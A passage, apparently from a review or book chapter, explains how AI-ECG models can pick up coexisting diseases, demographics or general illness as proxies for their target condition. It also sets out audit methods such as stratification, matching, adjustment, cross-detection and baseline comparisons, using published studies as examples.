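A proxy effect needs two things. The companion disease has to change the ECG, and it has to be more common in patients with the target condition than in everyone else. There are four ways for the two diseases to become associated (an arrow means "causes"):

| Link | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion causes the target | companion → target | Left bundle branch block can weaken the left ventricle |
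| The target causes the companion | target → companion | Cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, causes fluid in the abdomen |
| Something else causes both | companion ← shared cause → target | Heavy drinking damages the liver and the heart muscle |
| Only testing links them | companion → tested ← target | Doctors order a scan for signs of either disease |

In left bundle branch block, part of the heart's wiring has failed, so the electrical signal reaches the left ventricle late. The ventricle then contracts out of step, which can weaken it over time. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which 17% to 38% of patients with the block and a previously normal ejection fraction later developed a weak ventricle.

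Many real pairs fit more than one row. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and heart failure each make the other more likely. In *Electrocardiogram-based diagnosis of liver diseases*, Lopez Alcaraz, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2024) describe how cirrhosis can damage the heart muscle, chronic heart failure can injure the liver, and inflammation or low potassium can affect both organs.

If the target disease and the coexisting one are associated for biological reasons, the association should hold, at least roughly, when the model is used at another hospital, but if it comes from which patients were tested, it can disappear as soon as doctors change their referral habits.

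### A sign of the disease, or its company?

In aortic stenosis, the left ventricle has to push harder to force blood through the narrowed valve. Its muscle thickens, and the thicker muscle changes the ECG:

aortic stenosis → thickened muscle → ECG

The valve itself produces no electrical signal, so an ECG model can detect stenosis only through its effects, such as thickened heart muscle. Thickened muscle is therefore a legitimate sign of the valve disease. An auditor who compared only patients with equally thick muscle would remove much of the model's valid signal and might wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing about valves.

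Suppose many of the patients with stenosis also have lung disease from smoking, which changes the ECG too. A patient with stenosis who never smoked will lack those changes, and a smoker with lung disease but a healthy valve will show them. An auditor can ask whether a sign would be absent if the patient had never developed the target condition. Muscle thickening caused by the narrowed valve would be absent, but the ECG changes from lung disease would remain.

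Thickened heart muscle is a legitimate sign of aortic stenosis, but it can still cause false alarms because high blood pressure also thickens the muscle. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* tested a model on 5,425 patients and found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 65%. High blood pressure and coronary artery disease were more common in the 1,530 patients with false alarms than in the 2,800 the model correctly classified as negative. The model could be detecting thickened muscle regardless of its cause, but it could also be responding to age or other ECG changes associated with high blood pressure.

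Left bundle branch block is an awkward case because it is a cause of the target condition rather than a sign of it. A model that flags everyone with the block will find many weak hearts, but each flag will show only that the patient has a risk factor, which the doctor can already see on the ECG.

### Ten thousand patients

Suppose 10,000 patients have an ECG, and 20% of them have a coexisting disease, C. The target condition affects 50% of the patients with C and 5% of the rest.

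| | With C | Without C | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Have the target | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Don't have the target | 1,000 | 7,600 | 8,600 |

A model that detects C perfectly and nothing else would flag all 2,000 patients with C, including 1,000 of the 1,400 target cases. Its sensitivity would be 71% and its specificity 88%. For a model that gives only two scores, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.80, which a developer could publish.

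However, all patients with C have the same score, so the AUROC among them is 0.50. The same is true among patients without C. The 0.80 comes entirely from comparing patients who have C with patients who don't. In 63% of all possible pairs of one patient with the target and one without, the patient with the target has C and the other doesn't, and the model ranks every one of those pairs correctly.

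The same model can also produce a gap between groups of patients. In a second group of 10,000, C might be just as common and just as closely tied to the target, but the target might affect 15% of the patients without C, perhaps because it has another cause in that group. The second group would then have 2,200 cases and the model would still catch only 1,000, so its sensitivity would be 45%, compared with 71% in the first group. If the first group were men and the second were women, a subgroup audit would show a 26-point gap by sex. Collecting more ECGs from women wouldn't close the gap as long as the model responded only to C.

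### Stratifying and excluding

An auditor first needs a list of diseases likely to coexist with the one the model is meant to detect. Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp (2024), in *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool*, trained one model to predict 1,076 diagnosis codes from emergency department ECGs, and calculated how strongly the codes were associated with each other. On a scale where 1 means that two codes always occur together, kidney disease and dialysis scored 0.84, and the eye and nerve complications of type 1 diabetes scored 0.64. An auditor with hospital records can run the same check before testing a model.

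Stratifying means measuring performance separately in patients with and without the companion, as in the example. It exposes a model that detects only C, but it treats all patients with C as alike. Suppose half of the patients with C have a mild form, in which 30% have the target, and half have a severe form, in which 70% do. A model that distinguishes mild from severe C, but does not detect the target itself, will have an AUROC of 0.70 among the patients with C, which the auditor would mistake for a real signal.

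Stratifying by the coexisting disease can also make a sound model look bad. Patients who all have that disease tend to resemble one another, so case mix alone can lower the AUROC. If the disease is rare, the stratum may also have too few patients for a reliable estimate.

Testing a model only on patients without C prevents it from using C to predict the target, provided that the records are complete. Suppose they miss C in a fifth of the patients who have it. The supposedly C-free group then contains 400 patients with unrecorded C, and half of them have the target. The model that detects only C flags those 400, catches 200 of the group's 600 cases, and scores an AUROC of 0.65, instead of the 0.50 it would score if everyone with C had been excluded.

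Excluding patients with the coexisting disease creates a different problem when the target disease causes it. Leaving out patients with thickened heart muscle, for example, would remove most of the advanced cases of aortic stenosis and leave the mild ones, which are harder for any model to detect. AUROC could then drop because the model had relied on the thickened muscle or because the remaining cases were mild. The result also wouldn't show much about how well the model works in patients with both conditions, and a hospital will use the model on them too.

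### Matching and adjusting

The auditor can match patients by pairing each one who has the target with one who doesn't but has the same companion diseases, and usually the same age and sex. In the example, the auditor would pair the 1,400 cases with 1,000 patients who have C but not the target and 400 who have neither. C is then equally common in both groups, and the AUROC of the model that detects only C falls to 0.50. The hip fracture study in the previous section used this method.

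Matching can account for several coexisting diseases at once, but only if they were recorded. It also discards patients, here all but 1,400 of the 8,600 without the target disease. Half of the matched set has the target disease, so the positive predictive value and calibration measured in it don't apply to a real clinic. If the auditor matches on a legitimate sign of the target disease, the result shows only how well the model detects the disease from other information.

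Adjusting keeps everybody. The auditor fits an equation to predict the target from the model's score and the companion together:

log-odds of the target = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × companion

If *b* is clearly above zero, the score carries information that the companion doesn't. In a very large dataset, even a trivial *b* will be statistically significant, so it helps to compare AUROCs as well. In the example, C alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, so if adding the score leaves it at 0.80, the score has contributed nothing.

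This simple equation assumes that a given rise in the score means the same thing in patients with and without C, which may be false. It also assumes that the record of C is accurate and detailed enough. Errors in that record leave some of C's effect behind, and the equation credits it to the score. Adjusting for a shared consequence of the two diseases, such as admission to hospital, can even create an association between diseases that have nothing to do with each other. (Data limited to patients who had an echocardiogram can have this fault before anyone adjusts for anything.)

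### Cirrhosis with and without fluid

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that an ECG model could detect cirrhosis with an AUROC of 0.908. Advanced cirrhosis often causes ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and a later commentary suggested that this fluid was confounding the result. That is plausible because the chest's shape and electrical conductivity both affect an ECG.

Strodthoff and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.906 for cirrhosis and 0.973 for alcoholic cirrhosis with ascites. They say that it also scored highly for cirrhosis without ascites, and argue that this rules out ascites as the real signal. The higher figure with ascites suggests that the fluid may help the model, but those patients are also sicker, and the difference is harder to interpret because one figure covers a single cause of cirrhosis and the other covers all causes.

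In a closer comparison, Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues used records from Boston to train simpler models on eight standard ECG measurements plus age and sex, then tested them there and at a hospital in South Korea.

| Target | AUROC, Boston | AUROC, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| All alcoholic cirrhosis | 0.789 | 0.859 |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis without ascites | 0.782 | 0.878 |

Excluding patients with ascites barely changed the result in Boston and raised it slightly in South Korea, which suggests that these models don't depend on ascites to detect the disease. A fall would have been hard to interpret, because the exclusion also removes the patients with the most advanced disease.

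The predictions may also depend little on the heart, since age was the most important input for every liver condition and sex ranked high as well. The South Korean figure for patients without ascites rests on 279 ECGs from 93 patients. The published interval, 0.877 to 0.878, is far too narrow for so few people, and a standard formula gives a margin of roughly plus or minus 0.03 to 0.05. The diagnosis code for alcoholic cirrhosis "without ascites" also covers cases where ascites wasn't specified, so some of these patients may have had it.

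### Left bundle branch block at the Mayo Clinic

Harmon, Carter and colleagues (2022) give the clearest example of stratification in AI-ECG in *Real-world performance, long-term efficacy, and absence of bias*. They tested a Mayo Clinic model for low ejection fraction (40% or less) on 44,986 patients. The ECGs dated from 2019, after the developers had finished the model, and each patient had an echocardiogram within two weeks of the ECG.

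If the model were only recognising left bundle branch block, its AUROC among patients with the block should be close to 0.5, because it could not tell which of them had a weak heart. The AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.903 for all patients.

This rules out a model that detects only whether the block is present, but not one that also detects how severe it is. Lee, Lee and colleagues studied ECGs from a South Korean hospital, all of them showing the block. The QRS complex, the part of the trace produced as the ventricles contract, lasted 165 milliseconds on average in patients with low ejection fraction and 149 in the others. The published spreads suggest that a model using only this width would have an AUROC of about 0.70. A wide QRS complex may reflect a severe block, or a large, failing ventricle that takes longer to activate, so stratifying by the block can't show whether the model is detecting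 the block's severity or the low ejection fraction.

The AUROC within a stratum also doesn't change when something raises every patient's score equally. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.92 both in patients with a coexisting disease and in patients without it, and its threshold gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84% in those without it. If the coexisting disease raises every score by one standard deviation, specificity among patients who have it drops to 50% and sensitivity rises to 98%, even though the AUROC in that stratum is still 0.92.

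Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* that the model's specificity at the Mayo Clinic was 0.745 in patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.364 in patients with left bundle branch block. Nearly two-thirds of patients with the block and an adequate ejection fraction therefore got a false alarm.

The model had the opposite problem in patients with a completely normal ECG. Its specificity was 99.1%, but it detected only 19.4% of those with low ejection fraction. The AUROC in this group was 0.80, so the scores did help distinguish patients with low ejection fraction from those without it, but the threshold was too high to detect most cases. Patients with low ejection fraction and a normal ECG resemble patient H in the first section, who had a weak heart and nothing else. Harmon and colleagues suggest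 a lower threshold for normal ECGs. The phrase "absence of bias" in their title fits their results by race and sex better than it fits these.

### DeepECG

Lee, Son and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model, DeepECG, from the South Korean company VUNO. They trained it at one hospital and tested it on 52,787 patients at another, again with a cut-off of 40%.

| Patients | Number | Low ejection fraction | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
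|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52,787 | 4.9% | 0.947 | 91.5% | 84.7% |
| Normal (sinus) rhythm | 46,763 | 4.3% | 0.956 | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Diabetes | 11,795 | 7.1% | 0.939 | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3,280 | 9.9% | 0.906 | 92.6% | 70.6% |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 4,963 | 8.6% | 0.875 | 94.4% | 57.8% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3,098 | 16.0% | 0.868 | 93.4% | 59.6% |
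| Left bundle branch block | 553 | 39.8% | 0.859 | 99.1% | 21.9% |

The block is too rare to be the main thing DeepECG detects. Only 220 of the 2,563 patients with low ejection fraction had it. A model that recognised only the block would have an AUROC of about 0.54 in these patients. Leaving out everyone with the block would change DeepECG's overall sensitivity and specificity by less than one percentage point. Atrial fibrillation isn't the main signal either, since DeepECG detected 91.0% of the cases of low ejection fraction in patients with a normal rhythm.

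The block and atrial fibrillation both seem to raise the scores of patients whose hearts pump adequately. Lee, Son and colleagues attribute this to confounding. Both conditions are associated with weak hearts, so the model gives higher scores to anyone who has them, including people whose hearts are not weak. They compare this to a model that diagnosed HIV from brain scans, where age affected both the scans and the chance of having HIV.

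That explanation is reasonable, but a model can have low specificity without relying too heavily on a coexisting disease. Two in five patients with left bundle branch block did have low ejection fraction, so a good model should give patients with the block higher scores. We can compare DeepECG with a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model that ranks patients equally well in each group and uses a single threshold that gives the same overall results. If the scores follow bell curves, that model's specificity would be roughly 55% to 60% in atrial fibrillation and 10% to 15% in left bundle branch block. DeepECG's figures are 57.8% and 21.9%, so its false alarm rates are about what we would expect from a model that weights these conditions correctly.

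Calibration within the stratum is the better test. A model is using the block correctly if its predicted risks for patients with the block average 40%, and giving it too much weight if they average 70%. Either way, the hospital has to decide whether an alert that fires for almost everyone with the block is worth having.

Other models behave similarly. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* reports a specificity of 78.3% overall, 50.0% with permanent atrial fibrillation, 41.1% with a pacemaker and 28.2% with left bundle branch block. These groups are small. The atrial fibrillation group had 74 recordings, and the interval for its specificity runs from 36% to 64%. *Artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for left ventricular diastolic function and filling pressure* concerns a different target, but specificity there also tended to be lower in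 patients with more illnesses.

### Does special training help?

A network trained only on patients with left bundle branch block can't improve its predictions by recognising the block, because every patient has it. Lee, Lee and colleagues took this approach, though their aim was to find the best model for such patients. They used 1,334 ECGs from 468 patients at a separate hospital to compare a general model for low ejection fraction with three versions trained or retrained on patients with the block.

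| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.899 | 96.6% | 41.3% |
| General, then retrained on patients with the block | 0.903 | 72.0% | 90.3% |
| Trained only on the block, identified by software | 0.879 | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| Trained only on the block, confirmed by experts | 0.841 | 72.2% | 82.6% |

The general model ranked these patients better than either network trained only on patients with the block. It can't be using the presence of the block to tell them apart, because they all have it. Retraining hardly changed the ranking (the difference in AUROC was not significant), but specificity more than doubled and sensitivity fell by a quarter. The general model's low specificity therefore came largely from its threshold, and a hospital could fix this by setting a separate threshold for these patients. Some of the false alarms may also be early warnings, because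 many people with the block later develop a weak ventricle.

DeepECG's developers tried another remedy that they call recalibration, though it does more than match predicted risks to observed rates. When a patient returns for another ECG, the model also receives up to three earlier ejection fractions and its own earlier scores. It then no longer flags every ECG from a patient with atrial fibrillation and a history of normal scans.

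| Follow-up patients | Specificity, before and after | Sensitivity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 51.8% to 90.0% | 93.6% to 78.6% |
| Left bundle branch block | 18.4% to 61.4% | 98.8% to 94.7% |
| Men | 70.6% to 90.5% | 92.8% to 81.8% |
| Women | 70.7% to 93.3% | 92.2% to 74.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from knowing the earlier scan results. At the second hospital, AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.940 with those results and to 0.920 with only the earlier ECGs. Sensitivity had been almost the same in men and women, but after the correction it was 8 points lower in women. An auditor who checked only the coexisting diseases would have missed this gap and called the correction a success. The subgroup figures need some caution, though. The paper reports an overall sensitivity of 87.4% after the correction, but 80.2% in patients aged up to 70 and 76.7% in older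 patients, and these can't all come from the same threshold.

### Holding the target fixed

The methods so far hold the coexisting disease constant and test whether the score still tracks the target disease. An auditor can also do the reverse, testing whether the score tracks the coexisting disease among patients with similar ejection fractions. Specificity in patients with the block is a crude form of this test, since it is measured only in people without the target disease.

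*Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure* (Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed analysis, using rank correlations between a heart failure model's scores and echocardiogram measurements in 8,147 patients at a Norwegian hospital. A correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 means the two always rise together.

| Measurement | Ejection fraction 40% or less | 41–49% | 50% or more |
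|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the wall between the ventricles | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Pressure in the arteries of the lungs | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Size of the left atrium | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Among patients whose ejection fraction was 50% or more, those with thicker heart walls and higher lung pressures tended to get higher scores. That correlation would be a warning sign in a model meant to detect low ejection fraction. It can be legitimate here because this model targets every kind of heart failure, including the kind with a normal ejection fraction, in which thick walls and high pressures are part of the disease.

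Wall thickness also correlated more strongly with the score in women (0.34) than in men (0.11), although the model never received the patient's sex. Stenhede and colleagues found a generally smaller difference in the same direction when they ran the model on the EchoNext data. A coexisting disease can evidently matter more in one group than in another, so it is worth checking for its influence within each group.

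### The New York test

For example, Zhou and colleagues stratified by comparing New York patients with and without valve disease or other structural heart disease. Their appendix shows how common each condition was.

| Finding on the echocardiogram | Training recordings | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wall at least 13 mm thick | 24.4% | 1,061 (19.5%) |
| Lung artery pressure of 45 mmHg or more | 18.9% | 699 (12.8%) |
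| Weak right ventricle | 13.2% | 419 (7.7%) |
| Leaking tricuspid valve | 10.6% | 353 (6.5%) |
| Leaking mitral valve | 8.5% | 337 (6.2%) |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 4.0% | 286 (5.3%) |
| Fluid around the heart | 2.9% | 69 (1.3%) |
| Leaking aortic valve | 1.2% | 66 (1.2%) |
| Leaking pulmonary valve | 0.8% | 20 (0.4%) |

Most of these conditions were more common in the training data than in the test data, so the model could have learned to detect them. But it performed about as well in patients with them as in patients without them, which is why Zhou and colleagues call its signals "not merely proxies". Columbia's baseline did worse in patients who had other structural disease or valve disease.

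The word "merely" is fair, because a model that detected only valve disease would have an AUROC near 0.5 in both strata, and neither model did. But in the worked example, the model that detects only C does equally badly with and without C, whereas the baseline did worse only in patients with valve disease. That looks more like difficulty with complicated patients, whose ECGs are abnormal whether or not their ejection fraction is low. The contrast between the baseline's decline and the new model's stability therefore doesn't show that the baseline relies on valve disease or that the new model gives it no weight.

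Zhou and colleagues compared AUROC and AUPRC in these strata. As in left bundle branch block, AUROC could stay steady even if everyone's scores rose. Sensitivity and specificity at the model's alert threshold would reveal such a rise, and calibration would show whether it was justified. The most useful figure would be sensitivity in patients with low ejection fraction and no other structural disease, since these are the patients a proxy effect would harm.

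The strata are also broad. "Other structural heart disease" includes both slightly thick walls and failing right ventricles, and thick walls are far more common than most of the other conditions. If the model relied on one of the rarer conditions, the group average could hide it. Some patients have more than one faulty valve, so the valve group contains between 353 and 1,062 people. If 30% of them have low ejection fraction, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.87 is plus or minus 3 to 5 points, so a modest decline could go undetected.

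The biggest omissions from the list may be left bundle branch block and atrial fibrillation, which caused problems for the Mayo and South Korean models. They are missing because an echocardiogram doesn't diagnose them. Yet incomplete left bundle branch block, a milder form, contributes more to Zhou and colleagues' score than any other ECG finding except "normal ECG". By the network's own estimate, only 8 of the 5,442 patients in the test set have it. The score responds to tiny changes in the network's probability for that finding, far below the threshold for diagnosing it. These changes may reflect slight conduction delays that accompany a weak ventricle, which would be a legitimate sign, or the score may be higher for anyone with slow conduction.

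This would be easy to test because the ECGs are public. By the same network's estimate, 166 of the test patients have a complete left bundle branch block and 414 have atrial fibrillation. If 40% of those with the block have low ejection fraction, as in the DeepECG data, there would be about 66 cases. An AUROC from so few patients would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points, but a specificity as low as DeepECG's 22% would still be obvious.

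## What do tests on other diseases and simple baselines reveal?

Stratifying, matching and adjusting work only for a coexisting disease that the auditor has thought of. In cross-detection, the auditor doesn't have to choose a disease in advance, but measures how well a model's scores for one disease identify every other diagnosis in the hospital's records. If a model for aortic stenosis detects kidney disease just as well, its alerts may depend little on the condition of the aortic valve.

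Some cross-detection is unavoidable. In the 10,000-patient example in the previous section, a perfect detector of the target would flag 50% of the patients with the coexisting disease C and 5% of the rest. Its AUROC for C would be 0.725, even though it doesn't respond to C at all. The model that responds only to C would score 1. A model's AUROC for C is therefore best compared with that of a perfect detector of the target, which an auditor can calculate from the reference standard. For Zhou and colleagues' model, an auditor could use the echocardiogram labels in the public New York data.

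### Five heart models with similar associations

Croon and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to six AI-ECG models in *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction*. *Circulation* accepted the paper under a new title, which begins *Phenotypic Selectivity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography*. The Yale-led team used one randomly chosen ECG from each of 233,689 people, drawn from hospital records and long-term research cohorts. Five models detect heart disease: a weak left ventricle, aortic stenosis, a leaking mitral valve, thickened heart muscle, and any structural heart disease. The sixth detects the patient's sex.

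Researchers measured how strongly each model's score was associated with a wide range of diagnoses. This gives each model a list of association strengths, one per diagnosis, and the lists for two models can be correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that the diagnoses most strongly associated with one score are also those most strongly associated with the other, in the same proportions.

The correlations between models ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. Every heart model's score was associated with its own target, but its associations with many other heart and circulation diseases were as strong or stronger. The same pattern appeared for heart disease that developed later. Croon and colleagues conclude that these models work more like general markers of heart risk than yes-or-no tests for one disease.

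A negative control is a comparison in which the effect under study should be absent, so if the effect appears, the method is producing it. The sex model was the negative control. For the heart models, the odds of an association were 2.16 to 4.41 times as high for heart and circulation diagnoses as for other diagnoses, and the sex model showed no such difference. The team also built six models for diseases outside the heart, and their associations did not resemble one another the way the heart models' did. Both results are evidence against the idea that any model trained on ECGs would produce this pattern.

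The sex model is an imperfect control because its score carries some information about heart risk. Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) notes an earlier report that patients whose sex an ECG model misclassifies tend to have a worse prognosis. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the identification of a sex-related cardiovascular risk continuum* (2025) used such a model to study differences in heart risk among people of the same sex. That information should have made the control look more like the heart models, so the contrast Croon and colleagues found is, if anything, more convincing.

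### Shared disease or a shared shortcut?

The correlations would be high even for excellent models, because heart diseases occur together. A patient with aortic stenosis often has thickened heart muscle and may develop heart failure. If the echocardiogram results had been tested as a seventh "model", they would have been associated with many of the same diagnoses. The label "any structural heart disease" also includes the other four targets, more or less by definition.

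Diagnosis codes also make the results harder to interpret. If doctors often forget to enter a disease's code, even a perfect detector of that disease will have a weak association with the code, and a stronger association with a related disease that is recorded reliably. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* (Hughes, Theurer and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its model achieved an AUROC of 0.87 for heart failure with a low ejection fraction when the labels came from diagnosis codes. Earlier work in the same cohort had reached 0.94 with labels from echocardiogram notes.

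Another reply is that different heart diseases put the same strain on the muscle, and a model that picks up the strain is detecting something real. The Norwegian heart failure study described earlier, *Associations between echocardiographic traits and artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography predictions of heart failure*, offers some support. The model's score was more closely associated with the heart muscle's shortening along its length than with ejection fraction. The association with shortening remained in patients with a normal ejection fraction. It also remained after adjusting for age, sex and recorded illnesses, so those can't fully explain it.

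*Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* describes a model that estimates left atrial volume. In three research cohorts, each standard-deviation increase in the estimate was associated with a 34% to 41% higher risk of later atrial fibrillation, after adjustment for established risk factors. An enlarged left atrium is known to accompany atrial fibrillation, so a model that estimates atrial volume should also predict the arrhythmia.

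None of this makes the models specific. If a narrowed valve and a weak ventricle raise a score equally, an alert can't tell the doctor which one the patient has. How much that matters depends on what happens next. A "false" alert for low ejection fraction may still lead to an echocardiogram that finds a bad valve. A doctor who started treatment for one disease on the strength of the alert would have a much bigger problem. Khera (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the evolution of the electrocardiogram*, lists selectivity among the field's critical challenges. (Khera is also an author of the Yale study, so this isn't an independent verdict.)

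Cross-detection also gives no information about the patients a model misses. To study them, an auditor can run the model only on people known to have the target disease. *Disease-focused evaluation of AI-ECG tools* discusses such a test in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Scores varied between forms of the disease and were markedly lower in the small group whose ECGs looked normal. Because everyone tested has the disease, this design can't measure false alarms.

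### Thirty-five conditions from four detectors

Hughes and colleagues investigated which diseases can be detected from an ECG. They built PheWASNet, a network that scores 1,243 conditions at once, and trained it separately at two California centres, Stanford and Cedars-Sinai, on patients drawn from a combined 2.3 million ECGs. They counted a patient as having a condition if its diagnosis code appeared within 30 days of the ECG.

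At Stanford, PheWASNet did better than chance on 1,110 of the 1,243 conditions, even after a Bonferroni correction. This is less impressive than it sounds because age, sex and general ill health all change the ECG, and nearly every disease is more common at some ages or in one sex. With this many patients, almost anything will be statistically significant. Hughes and colleagues therefore kept only conditions with at least 500 ECGs at each centre and an AUROC of at least 0.80 at Stanford and 0.75 at Cedars-Sinai, which left 78. Removing heart conditions and narrower versions of other entries left 37.

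They then used each condition's score to detect the others. They call two conditions co-detectable if each condition's score detects the other with an AUROC no more than 0.05 below that of the other's own score. For example, PheWASNet detected sepsis with an AUROC of 0.84 and respiratory failure with 0.86, but its respiratory failure score detected sepsis as well as its sepsis score did.

Four scores were enough to cover 35 of the 37 conditions, including the four themselves.

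| Score for | Conditions covered, including its own | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 16 | Sepsis, shock, malnutrition, delirium |
| Chronic liver disease | 7 | Jaundice, fluid in the abdomen |
| Neutropenia (too few of one type of white blood cell) | 6 | Leukaemia, bone marrow transplant |
| Kidney failure | 6 | Fluid overload, gangrene |

Only lung transplant and menstrual disorders were left over.

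Patients who have both diseases can't explain the sepsis result. Only 34% of the ECGs with a sepsis diagnosis also had a diagnosis of respiratory failure. A model that detected only respiratory failure, and did so perfectly, would flag those 34% and miss the rest. Its AUROC for sepsis could be at most (0.34 + 1) / 2, or 0.67, well below the observed 0.84. The score must be responding to something patients with either disease share.

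A fast heart rate is part of the signal. Heart rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.71 for sepsis, for respiratory insufficiency and for neutropenia. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a short equation for respiratory failure using heart rate and four other ECG measurements. Its AUROC was 0.75 for respiratory failure but 0.80 for shock, which it was not designed to detect. The score for cardiac arrest was also co-detectable with 12 of the 37 conditions. These results suggest that the scores detect how ill the patient is.

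Co-detectability doesn't prove that two diseases look identical on an ECG. Hughes and colleagues compared patients who had a condition with everyone else who had an ECG, many of whom were fairly well. Almost any sign of serious illness will separate a patient in intensive care from a healthy outpatient, as the amyloidosis experiment described earlier suggests. A harder test would compare patients who have sepsis but not respiratory failure with patients who have respiratory failure but not sepsis. If the sepsis score came out near 0.5 on that test, it would be of little use to a doctor diagnosing a sick patient.

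### What could a simpler model do?

A model may need very little information to reach a high AUROC. In *ECG for high-throughput screening of multiple diseases*, Sun, Kalmady and colleagues (2022) found that a network could detect 128 diagnosis codes with an AUROC above 0.80 in patients at 26 hospitals in Alberta. These codes included heavy or irregular menstruation, an enlarged prostate and preterm labour.

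The network received each patient's age and sex along with the ECG. If half the patients were men, sex alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75 for an enlarged prostate, because patients with the condition would always rank above women and tie with other men. Adding age would raise the AUROC further. Sun and colleagues warn that their network may have picked up other illnesses, medication or lifestyle, but they didn't report how well age and sex alone would have performed.

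That missing comparison is a baseline, a deliberately simple model that the more complex one should beat. Hughes and colleagues ran a set of them.

| Baseline | What it would explain | Result against PheWASNet |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | The network estimates age | AUROC 0.144 lower on average |
| Age, sex, race or ethnicity, and body mass index | The network estimates demographics and build | Higher AUROC for 10.1% of conditions |
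| A published ECG score for long-term risk of death from heart disease | The network measures general heart health | 0.094 lower on average |
| 555 standard ECG measurements in a linear equation | Familiar measurements carry the signal | 0.079 lower on average |
| The same measurements in a set of decision trees | Combinations of familiar measurements carry the signal | 0.067 lower on average |
| The same network with random settings | Training added nothing | 0.218 lower on average |

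Averages across diseases can mislead an auditor who wants to know about one disease at a time. For menstrual disorders, PheWASNet had an AUROC of 0.84 at Stanford. Age alone gave 0.82, and age with the other demographic details gave 0.92.

Those figures follow from differences in age and sex. Patients with a menstrual disorder were 41 years old on average, and everyone else was 62. Given the published spread of ages, a randomly chosen patient with the disorder would be younger than a randomly chosen patient without it about 83% of the time. Adding sex ranks every man below every woman. If about half the comparison patients are men, the AUROC rises to roughly (1 + 0.82) / 2, or 0.91.

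So the ECG needn't contain any trace of the disorder. A network that estimated age well and sex less well would have an AUROC of about 0.84. When Hughes and colleagues retrained PheWASNet on a single lead that records from the arms, the AUROC for menstrual disorders fell to 0.71. The other notable drop was for prostate cancer, from 0.74 to 0.58. Both conditions are specific to one sex, so the missing leads, six of which sit on the chest, had probably helped the network tell women from men.

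A model that loses to a baseline may still have some signal of its own. PheWASNet could in principle detect a little of the disorder but be bad at estimating sex. To find out, an auditor would add its score to the demographic equation and see whether the AUROC rises above 0.92. Beating a baseline rules out only the explanations that the baseline covers. PheWASNet beat the demographic baseline for sepsis, but it could have done so by detecting a fast heart rate, which that baseline doesn't include.

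Newer models make this check more pressing. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnyECG*, assembled 13.3 million ECGs and report an AUROC above 0.7 for 306 of 1,172 conditions. The AUROC was 0.803 for type 2 diabetes and 0.773 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease usually caused by smoking. Age and weight strongly predict diabetes, and age and smoking strongly predict COPD. Until someone compares these results with baselines that use only those risk factors, it is hard to say how much the ECG itself reveals about either disease.

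### Detecting a characteristic is not using it

Menstrual disorders are an unusually clear example of demographics serving as a proxy for disease. In most other diseases, demographics would have a subtler influence, and the concern is that a network could take race, age or sex into account unnoticed when it should be detecting disease.

Networks can detect a patient's age, sex and race from medical tests. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* describes models that identify sex and age from ECG patterns that human experts can't explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks that identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Obvious proxies predicted race far less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.55 for body mass index and 0.61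 for the pattern of diagnoses.

A disease model doesn't necessarily use race just because race can be predicted from its internal numbers. In PheWASNet, for example, shared layers reduce each ECG to 1,280 numbers, and each condition's score is a separate weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Some combination of the numbers must reflect sex, or the menstrual disorder score wouldn't work so well. The bundle branch block score uses the same numbers, but its weights may cancel that combination out. An auditor who trains a small program to predict sex from the 1,280 numbers will succeed, but won't learn whether the bundle branch block score depends on sex.

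In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker and colleagues (2023) found that reading a characteristic from a network's internal numbers is not enough to establish whether the network uses it, so they combined three other checks. They redrew the test set so that racial groups had a similar mix of ages and diseases. They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together, and examined whether the internal directions that separate sick from healthy patients also separate the groups. The gaps in error rates between groups shrank after they redrew the test set but did not disappear, so part of the apparent bias came from differences in the patients' ages and diseases.

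A more direct method changes how much of the characteristic the network encodes. Brown and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. For age, it works like this:

1. The developer gives the disease network a second task, estimating the patient's age.
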